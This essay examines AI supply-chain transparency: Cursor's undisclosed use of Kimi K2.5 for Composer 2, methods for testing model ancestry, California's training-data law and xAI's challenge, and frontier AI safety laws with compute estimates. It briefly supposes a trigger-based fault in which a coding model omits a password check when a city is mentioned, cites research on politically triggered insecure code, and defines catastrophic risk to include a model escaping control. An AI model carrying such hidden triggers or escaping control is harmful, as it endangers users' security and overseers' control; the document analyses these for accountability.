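The base model was Kimi K2.5, from Moonshot AI, a Beijing company whose backers include Alibaba. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. VentureBeat reports that a developer who goes by Fynn found the connection within hours of the launch. Fynn passed Cursor's traffic through a program that could read it and saw a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". The letters "rl" stand for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection for the previous Composer, and soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well.

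Cursor quickly confirmed the finding. Lee Robinson, its vice president of developer education, said about a quarter of the total compute came from the base model and the rest from Cursor's own training. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) quotes co-founder Aman Sanger, who called the omission "a miss" and promised to fix it for the next model.

Later that month, Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) named Kimi K2.5 and explained that Cursor had chosen it after testing candidates' knowledge of code, among other things. In early April the launch post linked to this report but still did not name Kimi. Sanger kept his promise in May, when Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* stated that the new version was "built on the same open-source checkpoint as Composer 2, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5". But *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a review of Composer 2.5, lists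 the data for the model's additional training as undisclosed.

### The duty to display Kimi's name

Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, and said it was "proud to see Kimi-k2.5 provide the foundation". It added that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under "an authorized commercial partnership".

A company that is allowed to use a model may still have to credit it. Kimi K2.5 came with a modified version of the MIT licence, a short and permissive software licence. The modification requires any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to "prominently display" the name Kimi K2.5 in its user interface. A user in Cursor's forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!* quoted the modification and asked why Cursor had not followed it.

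Cursor probably passed the revenue threshold. It had about 50,000 business customers and would have needed an average of only $400 a month from each. But Fireworks may have had separate terms with Moonshot that replaced the public licence, and Moonshot did not mention the display clause in its statement. Without seeing any such terms, outsiders cannot tell whether Cursor broke the licence.

The clause would have let ordinary users see whose model they were using while they used it. Its weakness is that Moonshot can waive it or decline to enforce it, and users have no say. Willison (2026) explains in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the licence for a later Moonshot model, from July 2026, requires large businesses that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement before any commercial use. This helps Moonshot find out who is using its work, but it doesn't inform the public because the agreement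 is private.

### Who built it?

Composer 2 had two developers, if a developer is an organisation that trains a model. By Robinson's figure, Cursor supplied three quarters of the compute, which suggests that it was the main developer. *Composer*, Cursor's product page for Composer 2.5, puts Cursor's share at 85 percent.

These percentages are a poor guide to what each company contributed. If training Kimi K2.5 took one unit of compute, Cursor used three units on Composer 2 and about 5.7 on Composer 2.5. The base model's share fell from 25 to 15 percent, although both versions started from the same weights. Compute measures how much training each company did, but not which of the base model's abilities or faults remained after Cursor's training.

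Cursor's own research suggests that the base model matters a good deal. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* reports that "better base knowledge" reliably produces a better coding agent. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 followed an earlier model, Kimi K2, whose compute the product page counts separately.

Companies other than Cursor and Moonshot may have contributed to Composer 2. In an April letter to Anysphere about the model, two US House committees cited accusations by American developers that Moonshot and two other Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of those developers' models through distillation, or training one model on another's outputs (House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2026). If this is true of Kimi K2.5, some of Composer 2's skill came from a company that neither Cursor nor Moonshot has credited.

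Responsibility for a fault is a more practical question than credit. If Composer 2 left out a password check whenever the surrounding code mentioned a certain city, and a customer lost data as a result, Cursor should answer to that customer first, even if the fault came from Kimi. Cursor chose the base model, had the chance to test it, sold the product and can withdraw it. The customer has no contract with Moonshot, and the MIT licence excludes any warranty.

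Moonshot still bears some responsibility, because it knows what went into the original training and may be the only party that can explain the fault or warn other companies using the same model. Its responsibility would be greater if it had known about the fault and kept quiet, as would Cursor's if Cursor had skipped obvious security tests.

Knowing the base model's name also helps trace a fault to its source. Anyone can download Kimi K2.5 and give it the same code. If Kimi also leaves out the password check, Composer 2 probably inherited the fault. If it doesn't, Cursor's training is the most likely cause. Blaming Moonshot would then be as unfair as blaming the video developer in the senator's case for refusals that another company had loosened.

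The name on the product can change as well. In July, SpaceX's AI division released Grok 4.5, the first model it had trained with Cursor, and Moon (2026) credited both companies in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*. SpaceX finished buying Cursor on 14 August (Cursor, 2026) and had renamed the product Grok Build by 2 December (Smith, 2026, *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*). A customer with a complaint about Composer 2 must now take it to SpaceX, which did not own Cursor when Cursor trained the model.

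### Testing a model's ancestry

Fynn found Kimi's name because Cursor had left it in an identifier. A more careful company would have changed the identifier, so researchers have looked for evidence that is harder to remove.

The simplest clue is the tokenizer, which splits text into the words and word fragments that a model reads. A company that adapts a model usually keeps its tokenizer, because the weights depend on it. If two models split thousands of unusual strings in exactly the same places, they may be related, but unrelated developers can also use the same public tokenizer. Average token size is even weaker evidence. Cursor noted in its launch post that Composer's tokens were similar in size to those of OpenAI's GPT models, yet Composer 2 came from Kimi.

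Weights provide much stronger evidence. Training normally starts from random numbers, so the weights of two separately trained models should match no better than chance. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a way to test this. The order of the units inside a layer is arbitrary, so a tester can shuffle them to make copies of one model that behave identically, then compare the original and each copy with the second model. If the two models were trained separately, the original would match the second model more closely than all of 99 shuffled copies only 1 time in 100.

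This calculation depends on assumptions about how the developers designed and trained the models, but the test still works after long additional training. A second test compares activity inside the models and can work even if a developer has deliberately disguised one of them. It can also show which parts of one model a developer reused in another. But both tests need the weights of both models. Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights, but Cursor offers Composer only through its own products, so an outsider would need Cursor's cooperation or a regulator's order.

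A third method needs only the models' answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test a suspected parent and child like this:

1. Choose random prompts for which the next token is hard to predict.
2. Give them to both models and to several control models that are not the child's ancestors.
3. Count how often each model's first token matches the child's.
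4. Report a link only if the suspected parent matches significantly more often than every control, after correcting for the number of comparisons.

For example, suppose that over 1,000 prompts the suspected parent matches the child 450 times and the closest control matches it 350 times. The standard test for a difference between two proportions gives

z = (0.45 − 0.35) / √(0.40 × 0.60 × 2/1000) ≈ 4.6

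A gap this large would occur by chance about three times in a million. If the suspected parent had matched only 370 times, the score would be about 0.9, which is no evidence of a link.

Nikolić and colleagues tried the method on more than 600 models. It found 80 to 90 percent of the real links, but 5 to 10 percent of the links it reported were false, which is too many to justify a lawsuit without other evidence. In the larger of their two collections, 383 of the 531 models were derived models. False links would probably make up a larger share of those reported in a market where few models were derived from the suspected parent.

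Some false alarms have causes other than chance. Two independent models for medical diagnosis may give similar answers because they do the same job, and using general-purpose models as controls can make any two coding models look related. The test can also miss a real link if the child model has been heavily retrained or its developer has deliberately disguised it.

Models can also have several ancestors, as Composer 2 does if Kimi K2 counts. In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) start with a pool of candidates and check whether any is unusually similar to the model in question. If so, they move the most similar one to a list of likely ancestors and repeat the check until no remaining candidate stands out. With enough prompts, the list should include every true ancestor in the pool at least 95 percent of the time. In trials with two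 true ancestors among 50 candidates, the list included both 96 percent of the time and averaged 2.1 models, so it rarely included an unrelated model. But the method cannot identify an ancestor outside the pool.

Probably neither method based on answers would have exposed Composer 2. The largest models in these experiments had 3 billion and 4 billion parameters (another word for weights), while Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion. Both papers are also about light changes to a model. Nikolić and colleagues expect extreme retraining to be rare because it would cost nearly as much as starting from scratch, but Cursor says it used about three times as much compute as went into the base model. A positive result would have been good evidence of a link to Kimi, but a negative one would have been only weak evidence that Cursor had trained Composer 2 from scratch.

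### Does a buyer need to know?

A programmer who wants working code at a low price might not care where the model came from. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's internal test, up from its predecessor's 44.2, and the news about Kimi changed neither score. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) points out that the price and the focus on coding also stayed the same. VentureBeat argues that the base matters less than people think because Cursor added valuable training of its own, including a method that teaches the model to summarise its work during long tasks. Naming Kimi doesn't seem to have driven away every business customer. The Composer 2.5 page quotes praise from employees of Coinbase and Ramp, although Cursor chose which customers to quote.

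This is probably enough for many individual programmers, but a company that builds its own products with the tool has more to consider. If the supplier has broken the base model's licence, the company could lose a tool it depends on, much as Presto's investors worried about losing the supplier behind its drive-through system. If the company works for the government, it may also have to explain which foreign technology handles its code.

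Performance scores can also miss an inherited fault. If a fault appears in one of every 10,000 tasks, a 500-task test has a 95 percent chance of missing it. The House committees' letter to Airbnb, which had used an Alibaba model for customer service, gives a possible example. The letter cites research by the security firm CrowdStrike in which politically sensitive terms made Chinese models more likely to write insecure code, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models*. This does not show that Kimi K2.5 or Composer 2 has the problem, but a security team that knows the base model can look up such findings and test for them.

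The politicians leading the investigation have made claims that go beyond this evidence. In the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026), John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, says that the models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities" and that their Chinese developers could hand over customers' data to China's government. In their letter to Anysphere, the chairmen report no such vulnerability in Composer 2 and ask whether anyone has looked for one. The risk to customers' data also depends on who runs the model, because an open-weight model can run on American computers without sending anything to its developer. A customer concerned about privacy therefore needs to know the names of both the base model and the company hosting it.

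Cursor's silence is some evidence that buyers care who made the base model. The Decoder suspects that Cursor didn't want to admit it couldn't build a leading model by itself, and VentureBeat says Kimi's Chinese origin was politically sensitive. Both explanations are guesses, and Sanger described the omission as a mistake. But if customers and investors cared only about performance, Cursor would have lost nothing by naming Kimi at the launch.

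The committees asked Anysphere for its internal messages about whether and when to disclose the base model, its reasons for choosing Kimi, its agreements with Fireworks and any security tests. They also asked what it was doing to tell customers which models process their data and which country each comes from. These requests are much closer to accountability in Bovens's sense than Sanger's apology, because a public body was putting specific questions to a named company. On 31 July, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) reported "productive discussions" with Anysphere and Airbnb and a new letter to the delivery company DoorDash. The committees now accepted that American companies may have good reasons to use Chinese models, including lower costs and competitive performance, and proposed concentrating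 safeguards on sensitive and high-risk uses.

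## California's training-data law and xAI's challenge

Cursor could launch Composer 2 without telling the public which model it came from, but California requires some disclosure about training data. Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which the governor signed in September 2024, has required developers since 1 January 2026 to publish a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind any generative AI system they offer to Californians. Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceX's AI division, is asking the federal courts to block the law.

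### What developers must publish

Section 3111 of the California Civil Code covers free systems as well as paid ones, and applies to systems released since 1 January 2022. The summary must cover twelve topics, which fall into four groups:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether it used synthetic data (data that AI generated)
- the types of data, the number of data points, and how the data serves the system's purpose
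- whether the data includes material protected by intellectual property rights, personal information, or aggregate information about groups of consumers
- how the developer cleaned the data, when the data was collected, and when the developer first used it

A company that substantially modifies someone else's model also counts as a developer, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Cursor would therefore probably have to publish a summary for Composer 2. But the twelve topics don't include the base model's name, and the judge in xAI's case left open whether the law covers systems a company licenses from others. Cursor might be able to describe only the data it added.

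AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. The state would probably enforce it through California's general law against unfair business practices, and its justice department has requested money to do so. The law also doesn't define "high-level", which matters more than any of the twelve topics because companies can publish very little, while xAI can argue that the state could demand a great deal.

### Two summaries side by side

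Mondaq reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published training-data summaries by 1 January 2026. xAI posted a short summary on 30 December 2025, the day after it sued. It lists broad categories such as public internet data and third-party material. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects other developers to model their summaries on OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* consists of five short paragraphs about all the company's systems at once. Anthropic's is longer. The table compares the two, using the passages of Anthropic's summary quoted or described by Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*

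| Topic | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, synthetic data | Public web data, data from commercial suppliers and labelling services, contributions from users who opted in, data generated internally |
| Amount | "Trillions of tokens" | "Billions of tokens" |
| Copyright | Includes data that "may be protected by copyright" and data in the public domain | "May include" material covered by other people's rights |
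| Personal and consumer data | "May include" both, despite steps to reduce personal information | May include consumer information if it is present in web content or acquired datasets |
| Collection period | From about 2018, and continuing | Varies by model, with details in the system cards |
| First use | 2021 | No date |

ChatGPT users can learn from OpenAI's summary that the company may train on their conversations and that they can opt out. Anthropic explains its use of personal data more fully in a separate notice. But an illustrator can learn almost nothing about whether either company used her drawings, because "may include" would be true whether a dataset contained no copyrighted pictures or a billion.

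Anthropic's figure for the amount of data, "billions", is hardly more useful. Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 model, on 15 trillion (15,000 billion) tokens. If Anthropic used a similar amount, "billions" is true but gives readers a very poor idea of the size.

Johnston also checked the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 and did not find the collection dates that Anthropic had promised in its summary. The summary also doesn't mention the pirated books at issue in the *Bartz* case or Anthropic's project to buy and scan books in bulk. Readers know about both from other sources, so they can see how much the summary leaves out. An AI detector classified the whole document as machine-written, which is embarrassing but matters less than whether anyone checked its contents. Johnston, a critic of the company, still thinks its summary may be the best among its peers.

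### The EU's form

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act also requires a public summary of training data. One purpose is to help people exercise their copyright and personal data rights, according to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). Unlike California, the EU gives developers a form to fill in, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls a "common minimal baseline".

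The form produces more information from the same company. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a single model in seven pages. OpenAI reports using more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images and more than a million hours each of audio and video. It names its web crawler, GPTBot, three of its own models that generated synthetic data, and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The form also asks whether the model is a version of an earlier one, so Cursor would have had to mention Kimi if it had filled in the form for Composer 2.

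OpenAI still avoided some of the questions. When asked whether it had signed commercial licences with copyright holders, it ticked "other" instead of "yes" or "no", and wrote that it enters into "broad partnerships". It gave categories such as "legal and government resources" when asked for the most relevant domain names it had crawled.

OpenAI also gives different dates in its two summaries. In the California summary, it says it began collecting data in about 2018. In the EU form, it dates the crawled data for GPT-6 Astra from about March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI existed. Both dates could be accurate, since somebody else presumably collected the earliest pages. But California's law requires developers to disclose when the data was collected, not when they started collecting it, so the California summary gives readers a starting date about five years too late.

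Other companies' forms have similar gaps. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin mostly gave the summaries a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No company had named the websites it crawled. Most used Common Crawl without giving the version, so the illustrator would not know which edition of the archive to search for her website. The grades reflect the lab's own reading of the Act, and regulators may be more lenient. Maynard notes that models on the EU market before August 2025 do not need a summary until August 2027.

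### xAI's three claims

xAI calls AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Its lawsuit makes three constitutional claims.

**Taking of property.** The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without fair compensation, and the Supreme Court has accepted that trade secrets can be property. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that xAI's claim depends on whether the owner could reasonably expect confidentiality when it developed the information. The law also covers models released before it passed, which helps xAI. But xAI must first show that compliance would reveal a trade secret, meaning information that is valuable because others don't know it and that the company has tried to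 keep secret.

xAI argues that California is violating the First Amendment by compelling it to speak about how it builds its Grok models. It also objects to the law's exemptions for certain security, aviation and military systems. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* reports that xAI argues the state cannot treat data for military models as more deserving of secrecy than data for creative writing. Sokhansanj finds this objection weak, since an exemption based on a system's purpose doesn't obviously favour anyone's opinions.

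xAI argues that the law is vague because it does not define "dataset" or "data point" and its list of topics is open-ended, so a company can't tell when it has disclosed enough.

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. According to PPC Land (2026), Bernal accepted that xAI had the right to sue, because it had disclosed only part of what the law might require and California had not promised to refrain from enforcing the law against it. But he found the trade-secret claim too abstract. xAI had admitted that many AI companies use overlapping datasets, and it had not alleged that its own were unique, unusually large or cleaned in a distinctive way. He also found the vagueness claim premature, and noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty.

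The First Amendment claim came closest to succeeding. Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on it, but a preliminary injunction requires that success be likely.

### Three legal tests

The court's choice of legal test determines how much California has to prove. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three possible tests.

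| Test | What the government must show | Where courts usually apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | Laws that tell people what to say |
| *Central Hudson* | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Commercial speech |
| *Zauderer* | The law is reasonably related to a substantial interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures by businesses |

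Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny but usually survive the more lenient *Zauderer* test. That test comes from a 1985 case about a lawyer who advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. Courts later applied it to many other disclosures, including cigarette warnings and labels on lamps containing mercury.

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made the lenient *Zauderer* test harder to rely on. California had required crisis pregnancy centres, which generally oppose abortion, to post notices about services. The Supreme Court struck the law down and held that the test did not apply to a notice about abortion, "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". Companies have since argued that other factual disclosures are controversial too. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has blocked a cancer warning about the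 weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. But in 2019 it upheld a notice about radiation from mobile phones, even though people also disagreed about that danger.

Bernal decided that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, because it gives people information for comparing AI products. He suggested the required facts might well be uncontroversial, but he applied *Central Hudson* instead of the lenient *Zauderer* test because the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He did not decide whether the law demands more than necessary.

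### The appeal

xAI argues in the Ninth Circuit that its summary is not commercial speech because it doesn't propose a sale and xAI has no financial reason to publish it. It wants the court to apply strict scrutiny. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit supporting California, replies that food companies have no financial reason to disclose saturated fat either. Its brief compares the summary to a list of ingredients, and notes that xAI's own lawyers made the same comparison when arguing that their data was secret.

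California calls the summaries "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University also supports the state, although a broad reading of the First Amendment would normally appeal to a group that defends free speech. Institute fellow Stephany Kim said in a press statement that AI companies "shouldn't also be the ones deciding what the public gets to know about them". In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the institute argues for a relaxed test when a law helps accurate information about products reach the public, and contends that xAI has not shown an undue burden.

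A group of AI researchers gives a more technical reason for disclosure. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) quotes their warning that undisclosed data can hide "benchmark contamination", or training on test questions, which was the worry about OpenAI's access to FrontierMath. But the summaries quoted here would not show whether this happened, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists the tests that appear in its data.

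California's supporters seem to have the better argument on whether *Zauderer* can apply at all. The Ninth Circuit held in the mobile phone case that the test is not limited to preventing deception, and a three-judge panel must normally follow the court's earlier decisions. The Supreme Court isn't bound by that decision and could use this case or another to narrow the test. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling for xAI could threaten other AI disclosure laws.

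The judges heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the lower court has paused its proceedings until the appeal is over. Developers must comply with the law in the meantime.

### Does origin get easier treatment than content?

None of the three tests distinguishes statements about a product's origin from statements about its contents. Federal appeals courts have upheld labels that gave facts of both kinds about something for sale. One in Washington upheld country-of-origin labels on meat, and another in New York upheld the mercury labels.

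The setting in which a label appears matters more. A label on a political video changes political speech, which the First Amendment protects most strongly, and California's rule for election deepfakes failed in *Kohls v. Bonta*. The same "AI-generated" label on a shoe advertisement would have a good chance of being upheld under *Zauderer*. Courts have upheld campaign finance disclosure, but for reasons specific to elections.

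Courts also consider whether a law requires a company to state a fact or make a judgement. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated hate speech and misinformation, because the reports would reveal the companies' opinions on disputed subjects. It also blocked a law requiring online services to assess the risks their products posed to children. Sokhansanj and Arnold conclude that a law requiring a company to disclose its data sources is easier to defend than one requiring it to assess its own model's bias.

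Producer disclosure therefore has a practical advantage, though no legal rule favours it. A developer can usually name its suppliers without expressing an opinion, but describing what a model might do often involves giving an opinion. Cursor might object that naming a Chinese base model is politically controversial, but the meat labels also named foreign countries.

### Too vague, or too revealing?

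Critics call the summaries useless, while xAI warns that complying with the law would destroy its trade secrets. Both could be right about different levels of detail. xAI will struggle to show that the law takes anything valuable from it if California accepts summaries like OpenAI's, but its claim becomes stronger if the state demands more detail.

Accepting vague summaries would also weaken California's free-speech defence. Under *Central Hudson*, the law must directly advance the state's interest in informing consumers. Bernal thought it "strained credulity" that no consumer could use information about training data. Bernal was right about training data in general, but it is hard to see how someone choosing between ChatGPT and Claude would use the summaries in the table.

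Companies could disclose some extra detail with little harm to their competitive position. Website owners can already see a crawler's name in their records when it visits, so publishing the name gives away nothing. Naming the edition of Common Crawl would reveal little more, since rivals can download the same archive. A full list of sources could reveal more. xAI argued in its reply brief that rivals could learn from even a partial list what data to collect, which is plausible for an unusual source that nobody else has found. The proportions in which a developer mixes its data and its methods of filtering are probably more valuable still, and copyright owners rarely need to know either.

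One compromise is to publish the basic facts and give the sensitive ones to a regulator in confidence. An Oregon drug-pricing law, which the Ninth Circuit upheld in 2025, requires manufacturers to report to a state agency, which publishes the information unless it is a trade secret. California's later law on the most powerful AI models, SB 53, lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish. A regulator with the full list of datasets could check the public summary against it, question the developer and penalize it for a false answer, which would be accountability in Bovens's sense.

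Confidential disclosure would also suit some risks better than publication. CAIDP, another group supporting California, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that removing certain data may be the best protection against people using AI to make biological or chemical weapons, and that outsiders can't tell whether developers have removed it. A public list of the removed material might help someone looking for it, but a regulator could check the removal privately.

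The illustrator would gain less, because she could not see the list and would depend on an official to act for her. A regulator could solve this by answering narrow questions, such as whether a particular website or book was in the data, without releasing the full list. OpenAI opposes even that much disclosure. In December 2025 its copyright counsel urged California lawmakers not to require developers to tell copyright holders whether a model had trained on their work (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025)).

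For now, copyright owners usually have to sue to find out which works a company trained on, and even then someone has to check the answer. In a case against Meta, the company identified only nine magazine issues, from a 17-year period, that it had used for training. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that the judge told Meta's lawyer the figure "seems rather fanciful to me".

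## Frontier AI laws: compute thresholds, safety reports and incident reports

California's training-data law applies to almost anyone who offers generative AI to the state's residents. A second California law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), applies to far fewer companies but requires more of them. It covers "frontier" models, meaning the most powerful ones, and has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow SB 53 closely, and both take effect on 1 January 2027.

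Frontier AI laws combine the two kinds of disclosure. They use facts about the producer, mainly its training compute and revenue, to determine which companies have duties. Those companies must publish information about their models' risks and report serious incidents to the state.

### Which companies have duties

The text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained such a model or started to. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

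The operations include the original training and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But a company that adapts another developer's model does not have to count that developer's operations as its own, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to exceed the threshold. The company that loosened the video model's refusals in the senator's case would almost certainly fall outside the law. New York also exempts companies that only host, license or build on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

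Both states started with broader bills. California lawmakers narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns", according to a State Assembly committee's analysis. They dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, and stopped covering foundation models below the compute threshold. New York's original text determined coverage by spending on compute and expressly included distilled models, according to a comparison on JD Supra. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the state then adopted California's revenue test for large developers and cut the maximum fines by 90%.

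### What they must disclose

A large frontier developer in California must publish a safety framework explaining how it decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages risks from using its own models internally. The developer writes the framework itself but is legally required to follow it. If the developer makes a significant change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

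Every frontier developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Developers can put all of this in a system card. The Illinois list is nearly identical, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

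SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A developer could therefore comply with the law without mentioning faked political films.

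The reports disclose very little about the producer beyond the company's contact details. They do not have to include funders, data sources, a base model or training compute, even though training compute is what brings a company under the law. If a developer releases a model without a report, outsiders can't tell whether the model fell below the compute threshold or the developer broke the law.

Some of the most useful information goes only to the state. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Frontier developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the office. Both kinds of report are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly account of incidents, but it must anonymise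 and combine the information, so the public may learn what went wrong but not whose model was involved.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Usual deadline for an incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Required independent audits | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

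California and Illinois shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and the developer must then alert a suitable authority such as the police.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's frontier models, unless the developer made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The ban resembles securities law, but investors can sue over a false prospectus, while only California's attorney general can seek penalties for a false safety report. Illinois and New York expressly rule out private lawsuits under their own laws, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

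The penalties are small for companies of this size. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it spends $1 million roughly every 13 minutes. A public finding that a company lied about a catastrophic risk would probably hurt it more than the fine.

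### Estimating a model's compute

Outsiders usually estimate training compute with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from how training works. For each token, a model does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text would therefore need

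6 × (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

That is less than a fifth of the amount in California's definition but more than the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model above that threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its provider must test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold, and a provider can argue that a model above it does not pose such a risk.

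Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula must count only these active parameters, or it will greatly overstate the training compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the base model for Cursor's Composer 2, has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses about 32 billion for each token. Moonshot trained it and its predecessor on roughly 30 trillion tokens in all. Counting only active parameters gives about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is below both thresholds, while counting all of them would give 1.9 × 10<sup>26</sup>, which is above both.

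Leading developers rarely publish either number, so most estimates for their models begin with guesses. The formula also covers only the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning adds more operations, because the model has to generate many attempts at a problem before it can learn from them. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and learning from it takes about six more. If the 200-billion-parameter model generated and learned from 10 trillion tokens, it would need another 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, nearly doubling the total. SB 53 expressly counts reinforcement learning, so anyone who applied the simple formula to a model with a lot of it might wrongly conclude that the model falls below the threshold.

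A developer may use a large model to write training text for a smaller one, or run hundreds of trial versions before the final one. SB 53 does not specify whether the compute for either counts toward its threshold. The simple reading is that neither does, which would let a distilled model stay well below the threshold while learning most of its abilities from a model far above it.

### Most Claude models were under the line

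On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. This is a rare first-hand figure, and Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, cites a clarification on X that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

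Four days earlier, the former White House adviser David Sacks had estimated that leading models used roughly 10<sup>27</sup> operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). That is more than ten times what most of the year's Claude models used. Sacks may have been referring to other companies' models, but anyone who applied his figure to Claude would have assumed SB 53 covered every new release.

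Anthropic is a large frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the line, since its revenue is far above $500 million. It probably has. "Most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that Claude Mythos and Fable used more while several versions of Claude Opus used less. But SB 53's duties attach to frontier models, so they would not cover everything Anthropic sells. For a Claude model under the line:

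- Anthropic would not have to publish a report when it released the model.
- Its safety framework would not have to apply to the model.
- The law would encourage Anthropic to report a critical safety incident involving the model, but would not require it to.
- The ban on false statements would not cover what Anthropic said about the model's catastrophic risks.

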